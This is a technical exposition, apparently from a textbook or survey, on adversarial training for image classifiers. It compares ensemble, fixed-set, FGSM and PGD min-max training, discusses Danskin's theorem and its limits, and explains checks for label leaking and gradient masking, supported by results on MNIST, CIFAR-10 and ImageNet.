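In all the methods so far, the strength of the adversarial examples depends on the network being trained. The network can reduce its loss on them by becoming robust or by making its gradients less useful to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which prevented the second for part of the training data by making adversarial examples on other, pre-trained networks whose weights stayed fixed.

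For each batch, the method randomly picks the current model or one of the frozen models and uses its gradients to generate adversarial examples. The objective is the mixed loss from the start of this section, averaged over these source models. When the source is frozen, the perturbation does not depend on θ, so changing the weights cannot weaken it. The frozen models' gradients can also be computed once, in advance. With three frozen models, only about one batch in four then needs a new gradient computation for the attack, so each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary FGSM training.

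The method is meant to defend against black-box attacks that transfer from another model. Tramèr and colleagues support it with a bound from the theory of training on several data sources. In a simplified version that uses only examples from frozen models, the bound limits the difference between the training loss and the expected loss under a future attack. The limit is the sum of a term that shrinks as the training set grows and a term that measures how differently the future attack and the training attacks rank models by robustness. A defender cannot calculate the second term without knowing the future attack, so the bound explains when the method should work but does not guarantee that it will.

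On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained four network architectures for 12 epochs with FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. They tested each network with 12 transferred attacks, made by running FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD on a separately trained network of each architecture. The table shows the error under the most damaging of the 12 attacks.

| Architecture | Examples from the current model only | With one frozen model | With three frozen models |
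|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B (convolutional, random pixels dropped in training) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C (convolutional, smooth tanh units) | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D (fully connected) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The improvement is clear for A and C. When trained without frozen models, architecture C had an error of 3.7% under FGSM with full access to its weights, and almost eight times that under the worst transferred attack. Training with three frozen models halved the worst transferred error. Architecture B had less to gain, probably because dropping random input pixels during training had already made its adversarial examples more varied. For D, one frozen model raised the worst-case error and three lowered it only slightly, although the average error over the 12 attacks fell from 23.5% to 15.6%.

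The frozen models had little effect on clean error, which rose from 1.0% to 1.4% at most. They made architecture A more vulnerable to FGSM on its own weights, and using three of them raised its error from 2.2% to 5.4%. The 2.2% came partly from misleading gradients, so the actual loss of robustness was smaller than this increase.

Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 is a useful comparison for these figures, since only about 6% of an average digit's pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to an ordinarily trained network and measured an error of at most 11.4% under white-box iterative FGSM. Architectures C and D had higher error with three frozen models, even though they faced only transferred attacks.

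### Why a fixed set can fail

All the adversarial examples can be generated from frozen models, either before training begins or to fine-tune a trained network for a few more epochs. In both cases, training minimises the average loss on a fixed set of points, and a model can fit all of those points without being robust.

In a constructed example with two features, every data point is (y, 0.2y), where the label y is +1 or −1, and an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3. The margin is the model's score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A frozen linear model with weights (1, 1) has a margin of 1.2 on every point. The most damaging perturbation against this model moves each point to (0.7y, −0.1y), which reduces the margin to 0.6.

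Suppose a new linear model, trained on the points and these copies, has weights (1, −2). It classifies them all correctly, with a margin of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the points and a larger margin, 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, on the copies. But an attack on the new model shifts the second feature the other way, producing (0.7y, 0.5y), where the margin is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. Under attack, the new model misclassifies every point, while the frozen model it was meant to improve on still classifies every point correctly.

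The weights (1, 0) also fit the points and the copies, and they keep a margin of 0.7 under the worst attack against them. We cannot tell these weights from (1, −2) by accuracy on the fixed set.

The failure comes from the second feature, which has the same sign as the label on the original points but the opposite sign on the copies, where the frozen attack has reversed it. With a negative weight on that feature, the model uses the trace of the old attack as a clue to the correct label, but a new attack need not leave the same trace.

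New attacks fix this problem. Once the training data include (0.7y, 0.5y), the weights (1, −2) no longer fit the data. Any linear model without a constant term that classifies both sets of copies correctly is correct everywhere in the allowed region, because its worst case is always one of the two. Two attacks are enough here because there are only two features. With hundreds or thousands of pixels, a new model can have weaknesses that no earlier attack exposed, so the trainer has to keep attacking the current model.

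The example shows an outcome that a fixed set permits, but training may not reach it. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this in practice, though on tabular data instead of images. Their models predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Rivas and Frank used PGD against a frozen, ordinarily trained model to make ten perturbed copies of the training records, then trained a new model on the originals plus the copies. They compared this with on-the-fly PGD training, which attacks the current model throughout.

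The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Random guessing scores 50%. The attack at ε = 0.3 is PGD, run against each finished model.

| Model | Training | Unaltered records | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | Fixed PGD copies | 69.56% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression | On-the-fly PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% |
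| Small neural network | Ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% |
| Small neural network | Fixed PGD copies | 78.61% | 4.45% |
| Small neural network | On-the-fly PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% |

Training on fixed copies was much worse than no defence. The neural network's result on unaltered records did not reveal this, since it was the best of the three. The logistic regression is a linear model, so its gradients cannot misdirect an attack, and its failure must come from the weights themselves, as in the constructed example.

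The experiment is limited evidence about images because the attacker could change only 6 of the 102 input values, and ε is in units of each feature's standard deviation. The on-the-fly training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the unaltered record, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of its nominal limit of 0.3. Rivas and Frank do not claim that this attack solved the inner maximisation. They kept only average results for the fixed copies, so the spread between runs is unknown, but differences of 42 and 70 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance.

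### Frozen examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and Yu (2019) provide the closest comparison on the image benchmarks in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*. They tested a version of the ensemble method in which every adversarial example came from one frozen, undefended network. They made three adversarial examples for each training image, using FGSM, a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, and PGD. They then trained a new network on these examples and the unaltered images. They also trained a network using PGD examples generated against its current weights.

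The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/256 on CIFAR-10, and PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of the limit. The last column gives accuracy under a black-box attack that uses PGD examples made on a separately trained undefended network.

| Benchmark | Training | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.40% | 23.70% | 0.00% | 3.41% |
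| MNIST | Frozen examples | 98.65% | 2.52% | 0.00% | 93.91% |
| MNIST | Current-model PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% | 96.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% | 22.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen examples | 87.17% | 57.91% | 11.35% | 85.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current-model PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% | 74.23% |

Training on the frozen examples gave almost no protection against an attacker who knows the weights. On MNIST, PGD fooled the network on every test image, and FGSM did more damage than it did to the undefended network, as in the constructed example. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under attack was 11.35%, barely more than that of a model that gives every image the same label.

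The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the networks also trained on different mixtures of images. However, the mixture seems unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. The frozen set also contained PGD examples, and the network trained on it learned to resist PGD examples from a similar source very well.

That resistance is valuable if attackers are limited to transferred examples, so a defender who relies on it is assuming that the weights stay secret. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on frozen examples was 11 points more accurate under transferred PGD than the one trained with current-model PGD, mostly because it had given up less clean accuracy. It was also more accurate, at 67.41% against 55.72%, when the transferred examples came from another PGD-trained network. Wang and Yu drew no general conclusion about whether training against fixed or changing adversaries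 defends better against black-box attacks.

Their own method keeps the mixed loss, but the attacker is a second neural network, the generator, which trains alongside the classifier. The generator takes an image and produces a perturbation within the limit. It trains to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier trains to lower its loss on the ordinary and perturbed images, weighted equally. The generator takes several training steps for each classifier step, because otherwise the classifier tends to overpower it. The generator has no direct access to the classifier's weights when it makes a perturbation, but it adapts to the classifier as both change.

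With this method, accuracy under white-box PGD was 87.09% on MNIST and 44.28% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly higher than with current-model PGD training, and clean accuracy was 91.08%, almost as high as without a defence. Such a small loss of clean accuracy would be remarkable if the robustness were real, but ten steps of PGD are weak evidence that it is. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.81% under FGSM and more than 28 points lower under PGD, so further steps might lower it more.

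## Training against the worst perturbation

Min-max training attacks the current model at every training step and trains only on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images x with their labels y. ρ(θ) is therefore the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

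The formula sets a goal but gives no procedure for reaching it. In practice, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point in its allowed region and run a set number of PGD steps.
3. Replace every image in the batch with its altered version and keep the label.
4. Compute the average loss on the altered batch and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the altered images as constants.
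5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
6. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD once per image at each training step. Restarts would add little, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### What a small worst-case loss would guarantee

A model that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so its cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in the allowed region is below log 2, no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify the image.

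The average worst-case loss, ρ, also limits the share of images on which some allowed perturbation can fool the model. Each such image adds at least 0.69 to the sum of worst-case losses, so their share is at most ρ/0.69. If ρ were 0.07, an attacker could fool the model on at most about 10% of the images. The bound is guaranteed only for the images in the average, so a bound computed on training images may not hold for new images, whose loss could be higher.

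The loss PGD finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss. If the loss on an image is 0.05 at the perturbation PGD finds and 3.0 at one it misses, the model looks safe on that image, but an attacker can fool it. Training can widen this gap, because a weight update may lower the loss PGD finds only by making damaging perturbations harder for it to find. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that training is difficult to monitor without a measure of how well the inner maximisation has been solved.

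### Danskin's theorem

Like FGSM augmentation, step 4 treats the altered images as constants, so the gradient seems to leave out how the attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is still the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that the allowed region is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

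φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ) over all δ in S*(θ),

where S*(θ) is the set of worst perturbations for the current weights. If there is only one worst perturbation δ*, the formula reduces to

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*).

Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights as in ordinary training. A tiny change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but accounting for that shift adds negligible loss compared with the direct effect of the weight change.

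The two-pixel classifier from earlier confirms this. Its worst altered image at ε = 0.1 is (0.5, 0.5). Differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss with respect to the weights gives (−0.19, −0.19), and so does freezing the image at (0.5, 0.5) and differentiating the ordinary loss.

Mądry and colleagues inferred from the theorem that if the gradient at a worst perturbation isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged two gaps between the theorem and their training. First, ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, put kinks in the loss, as does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They assumed that training would never land exactly on a kink. Second, PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the worst perturbations overall, so they applied the theorem to a smaller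 region in which the perturbation found is the worst. This supports the weaker conclusion that the update lowers the loss at that perturbation.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows non-differentiable points but still requires a true maximum. At a weaker perturbation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can be zero, in which case training stops even though the worst-case loss is still high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

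### When several perturbations are equally bad

Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, found an error in the corollary. Mądry and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference holds for a smooth function, but the maximum of several functions can have a kink from which it rises in both directions.

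Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, present a counterexample that he and Latorre's group constructed. The model has one weight θ, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so the search may return δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, and by the corollary a step that lowers θ should reduce the worst-case loss. But moving θ to −0.1 raises it from 0 to 0.1. Smaller steps raise it less, but no step size lowers it.

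In this example, |θ| is already at its minimum, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, a gradient step can raise the worst-case loss even when a different step would lower it. Let the loss be 2aδ + b, with weights a and b, so that the worst-case loss is 2|a| + b, and start at a = 0. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it moves a to −0.2 and lowers b by 0.1. The worst-case loss rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the search returns δ = −1, the gradient is (−2, 1), and the step raises the worst-case loss by the same amount. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers the worst-case loss by 0.1.

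Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses the same idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as a method that takes several adversarial examples and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. Those networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, as the theory requires. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, and they write that current theory cannot explain why.

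It is unclear how often ties occur in real networks. Cevher points out that PGD runs from different starting points end at distinct perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues also found. But the counterexample needs the losses to be exactly equal. Near-ties can still cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. With a = 0.01 in the two-weight example, δ = 1 is the only worst perturbation, and a tiny step against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss. But a step of 0.1 takes a to −0.19 and raises the loss by 0.26.

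Training can still work despite an occasional step in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that if the loss were convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst perturbation would be a subgradient. Subgradient steps sometimes raise a convex function, but they still approach its minimum if the steps shrink suitably over time. In the one-weight example, a fixed step of 0.1 can leave θ alternating between 0 and −0.1 indefinitely, while shrinking steps make it converge to 0. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so this argument gives a reason to expect that training can work but doesn't prove that it will. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* gives a case in which alternating between attack and update fails to converge, even though a robust solution exists.

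### High loss and wrong answers

The inner maximisation increases the loss, which does not always produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. With ten classes, the answer is always right when the cross-entropy is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above log 10, or about 2.30. Between these values it can be either.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, base their criticism on this middle range. In a ten-class version of their example, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 11%, one wrong class with 9% and the other eight with 10% each, so the answer is right but the loss is 2.21. Another gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

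If the true worst-case cross-entropy is below 0.69, no perturbation in the region causes an error, and the bound on the average holds as well. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using cross-entropy in this way "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained model. Their objection matters when the worst-case loss stays high, as it usually does on CIFAR-10.

Their alternative gives the attacker and the defender different objectives, so they call the game non-zero-sum. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the correct one, then keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The largest possible gap is positive exactly when some allowed perturbation causes an error. The defender then lowers the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. The equivalence depends on finding the largest gap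 exactly, but the search uses gradient steps and can miss the worst case, just as PGD can.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using either ten-step PGD training or ten-step training with the new method, BETA-AT. They tested each model with five attacks and used a separate validation set to choose the best point in training. At that point, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 43.6% for PGD training and 44.3% for BETA-AT, and clean accuracy was 83.7% and 85.4% respectively. By the end of training, the lowest accuracy had fallen to 39.5% for PGD training but only to 44.1% for BETA-AT. Stopping PGD training early therefore removed most of the difference, because BETA-AT's benefit came mostly from avoiding a decline late in training.

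Mianjy and Arora also change what the attacker maximises, to a lower bound on the classification error. They prove that training converges for two-layer networks, but the proof assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data.

These criticisms don't invalidate the min-max objective. A small worst-case loss would still guarantee robustness to the allowed perturbations, and the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed is still the exact gradient of the worst-case loss if that perturbation is the only worst one and the loss is smooth there. But the criticisms do mean that not every PGD update is guaranteed to make the model more robust. The case for such updates is mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That loss covers only the perturbations PGD found, so separate attacks on the trained model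 are needed to confirm the improvement.

### The recipes for MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives Mądry and colleagues' settings.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | 0.3 (0–1 scale) | 8 (0–255 scale) |
| PGD in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
| Starting point | Random, one run | Random, one run |
| Network | Convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2×2 max-pooling, then a layer of 1,024 units | Residual network with 16, 160, 320 and 640 filters |
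| Preparation of images | Pixels between 0 and 1 | Random crops and mirror images, each image standardised |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest PGD test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Their paper omits the batch size, the learning rate and the length of training, so anyone implementing the method has to take these from the published code or another recipe. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) give more of these details in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. On MNIST they trained for 500 epochs in batches of 200, with the same PGD settings as in the table. On CIFAR-10 they trained a smaller residual network for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with ten PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 16, twice the usual limit.

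Settings that suit ordinary training may not suit adversarial training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger gradients that vary more from batch to batch. This slows the most common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each weight update over to the next.

### Why network size matters

A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training image from the boxes around images of other classes. This can require a much more complicated boundary than separating only the images themselves, as an ordinary classifier does.

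Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with networks of increasing size. They started with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled these numbers. Small networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples, they learned to give every image the same label.

A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, which no attack can raise. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the image, ignoring the image is the better solution to the min-max problem, and training can collapse to it. The signs of this collapse are a training loss stuck near 2.30 and a clean accuracy near 10%. The collapse doesn't mean that the code is wrong, since the same network may learn well from unaltered images.

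On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide, and which so had roughly a hundred times as many weights. With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. With ordinary training, accuracy under the same attack was 0.8% for the narrower network and 3.5% for the wider one, so extra size adds little robustness without a strong attack in training.

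The robust MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales a pixel, subtracts a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the filter subtracts 0.4 without rescaling, for example, a background pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still produces zero. The network had learned a softer version of rounding the pixels, the shortcut that makes MNIST an easy test. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

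### What an update costs

A forward pass computes the loss from an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient from the loss. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each per image. The table counts these pairs per training image.

| Training | For the attack | For the weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
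| Each image plus an adversarial copy made in advance | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of each batch replaced by FGSM examples | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each image plus a new FGSM copy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FGSM examples only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD examples only, CIFAR-10 recipe | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD examples only, MNIST recipe | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Each image plus a new PGD copy, MNIST recipe | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| BETA-AT with ten steps and ten classes | 90 | 1 | 91 |

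The CIFAR-10 recipe for min-max training therefore needs about 2.7 times as many passes as augmentation with a new FGSM copy of every image, and the MNIST recipe needs nearly 14 times as many. The table excludes the one-off computation needed to make examples in advance. A careful implementation of FGSM augmentation can also skip one forward-backward pair, because one backward pass through the unaltered image can give the gradients for both the pixels and the weights.

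Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, give a similar rule of thumb, which is to multiply the ordinary training time by the number of attack steps. The extra computation is manageable on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the much larger ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used 53 machines with one graphics card each, and training still took about six days.

### Ordinary, FGSM and PGD training compared

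The extra passes allow a stronger search. Mądry and colleagues measured its effect by training the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and testing each version on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8.

| Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

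FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by almost five points and produced no robustness to PGD. If FGSM had been the only attack tested, it would have looked like the best of the three defences by a wide margin. The network classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, which is a sign that it had adapted to the attack instead of becoming robust.

Both adversarial versions were trained on altered images instead of the originals, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search's strength. It doesn't directly test adversarial data augmentation, which would also keep the originals. It isn't clear that adding the originals would help, because they contain no information about the perturbations that FGSM misses.

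Keeping the weights secret doesn't protect the FGSM-trained network either. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy from different random weights and used PGD to attack that copy. The original network misclassified all of the resulting images. When they repeated the experiment with two PGD-trained networks, the original classified 64.2% of the images correctly.

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by another three points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 45.8%. The narrower network's accuracy under the same attack was similarly 0.0% after FGSM training and 43.7% after PGD training. The gap between the two training methods may be narrower at smaller perturbation limits, where FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

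### PGD examples alone or mixed with clean images

Anyone training with PGD must choose whether to keep unaltered images in the loss. The min-max objective doesn't require them, since the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than its ordinary loss. Unaltered images add almost nothing if training can make the worst-case loss tiny. Otherwise, they shift the balance from robustness towards clean accuracy.

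Kannan and colleagues added the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss with equal weight and wrote that this worked better than solving the min-max problem as stated. Their MNIST results do not support that claim. The mixed loss gave 98.5% accuracy on clean images, 93.2% under white-box PGD and 96.0% under transferred PGD. Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples alone and reported the same accuracy under both attacks, with a higher clean accuracy of 98.8%.

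Kannan and colleagues used the mixed loss as the baseline for their main method, adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty for differences between the class scores of an image and those of its altered copy. They reported that the method raised white-box accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 3.9% to 27.9% on ImageNet.

The large gain did not hold up against later attacks. According to Mosbach and colleagues, Engstrom and co-authors reduced the accuracy of a logit-pairing model on ImageNet to 0.6%, although Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended a different version that also trains on adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues then tested several versions on 1,000 images from each benchmark. Their strongest attacks used 200 large PGD steps with 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps with 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16.

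| Benchmark | PGD examples in each batch | Logit pairing | Clean | PGD, training settings | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | No | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | All | No | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | Half | Yes | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All | Yes | 98.4% | 96.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | No | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | No | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
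| CIFAR-10 | Half | Yes | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | Yes | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

On MNIST, logit pairing improved accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points with mixed batches and reduced it by 2.3 points with PGD examples alone. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by 3.2 points with mixed batches and made almost no difference without them. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that is harder to search.

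The rows without logit pairing compare the two kinds of batch directly. On MNIST, training on batches made half or entirely of PGD examples gave accuracies that differed by two images in 1,000 under the strongest attack, which could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10, mixed batches gave 8.1 points more clean accuracy, and the difference in robustness was again too small to matter. However, both CIFAR-10 networks scored below 10% under the strongest attack, which is worse than giving every image the same label. Because neither defence was robust at ε = 16, the result is weak evidence about the usual limit of 8.

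Kurakin and colleagues varied the mixture more finely on ImageNet, with a one-step attack at ε = 8 and batches of 32 images. Altering only 4 of the 32 raised accuracy under that attack from 27.8% to 69.4%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 78%. Altering more than half did not improve robustness significantly further and lowered clean accuracy by up to one additional point. Networks trained this way remained vulnerable to many-step attacks, so the best proportion for PGD training may be different.

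## Signs of false or fading robustness during training

A falling training loss is weak evidence that a defence is working, because a network can lower the loss by making the training attack fail without becoming robust. Even with a strong attack, robustness on the training images can keep improving while robustness on new images gets worse. Developers can detect both problems during training, and most of the checks take little computing time.

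### Label leaking

FGSM changes an image to raise the loss for the correct label, so the label affects which way each pixel moves. With the two-pixel classifier from earlier, FGSM changes an image labelled +1 by (−0.1, +0.1) and an image labelled −1 by (+0.1, −0.1). Anyone who could isolate the change could tell the label from it alone. The linear classifier can't exploit this, because the change always lowers the score of the correct class. A deep network is more flexible and can learn to recognise the pattern that FGSM adds to pictures of cats, then answer "cat" when it appears.

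Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect on ImageNet in 2016 and named it label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the matching example made without it. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. A working attack should never help the model, so if accuracy is higher under attack than on unaltered images, the attack is defective. Kurakin and colleagues also trained and tested a network with the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. Its accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and, as expected, lower under attack, at 73.4%.

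These figures are only of historical interest, but the sign is still useful. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues showed it too.

Labels can also leak without producing this sign. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, where the leak was largest. FGSM caused far more than 79 errors, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and the leak went unnoticed. The reliable check is to make each example twice, with and without the correct label, and count the images on which only the version made without the label fools the model.

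To avoid label leaking in tests, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack with the class the model predicts instead of the correct label. Label leaking also disappears with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

However, the predicted class worked badly in training. In their comparison of one-step methods on ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8 was 37.9% without adversarial training. Training on examples made with the predicted class raised it only to 40.9%, while examples aimed at a random class raised it to 76.5% and examples aimed at the least likely class to 76.2%. Fixing the leak makes the measurement more accurate, but even these networks are robust only to one-step attacks.

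### Gradients that mislead the attack

One-step training can go wrong without any leaked label. When FGSM replaces the inner maximisation, training minimises the average of L(θ, x′, y), where x′ is the FGSM image. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can make this loss small in two ways. The network can be robust, in which case

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0,

with the maximum taken over all allowed δ. Or FGSM can fail to find the damaging perturbations, in which case

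L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. Both solutions have equally low training loss, so the objective does not favour the robust one.

A one-pixel example shows how FGSM can fail. Suppose the loss is 0.10 on the unaltered image. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss rises to 0.12 at a change of +0.01, then falls to 0.05 at +0.3. As it gets darker, the loss dips to 0.09 at −0.01, then climbs to 2.5 at −0.3. Because the gradient at the unaltered image is positive, FGSM with ε = 0.3 brightens the pixel by 0.3, which reduces the loss to 0.05. The worst perturbation instead darkens the pixel by 0.3 and raises the loss to 2.5.

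PGD that starts from the unaltered image gets stuck at the small peak at +0.01 if its steps are small. If it starts from a random point, it has almost an even chance of beginning on the slope that leads to −0.3, so several restarts would very probably find the worst case. A random step before FGSM helps for the same reason.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this failure on MNIST by comparing the losses reached by FGSM and a strong iterative attack. They used the model's predicted class in the training attack, so label leaking can't explain the results. The architectures come from their experiment with frozen models. In the last column, the attack first moves each pixel up or down at random and then takes a shorter FGSM step, so the total change stays within ε = 0.3.

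| Architecture | FGSM loss ÷ iterative loss, ordinary training | The same, FGSM training | Error under FGSM, FGSM training | Error under random step + FGSM, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B (random pixels dropped in training) | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B without dropped pixels | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D (fully connected) | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

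FGSM training made FGSM a much worse approximation of the inner maximisation for every architecture. The true ratios may be even lower than those in the table, because the iterative attack may also have missed the maximum. Adding the random step produced almost seven times as many errors on the FGSM-trained network A, although it left less of the allowed change for the gradient step. The random step raised the error only from 64.7% to 69.7% on an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

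Dropping random pixels during training protected architecture B from most of this effect, but it slowed training considerably and gave the other architectures little benefit. Tramèr and colleagues found that architecture D was close to linear and therefore less prone to the problem. Its ratio stayed the highest, but the random step still nearly doubled its error.

In the ImageNet experiments, training with a one-step attack reduced the ratio from 19% to 7% for one network and from 17% to 8% for another. The first network's gradients had become longer on average, so the loss had not simply flattened around the images. Instead, the gradients pointed in less useful directions. A random step followed by one gradient step fooled this network on 64.8% of images, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps, so the network's own gradient was a worse first step than a random one.

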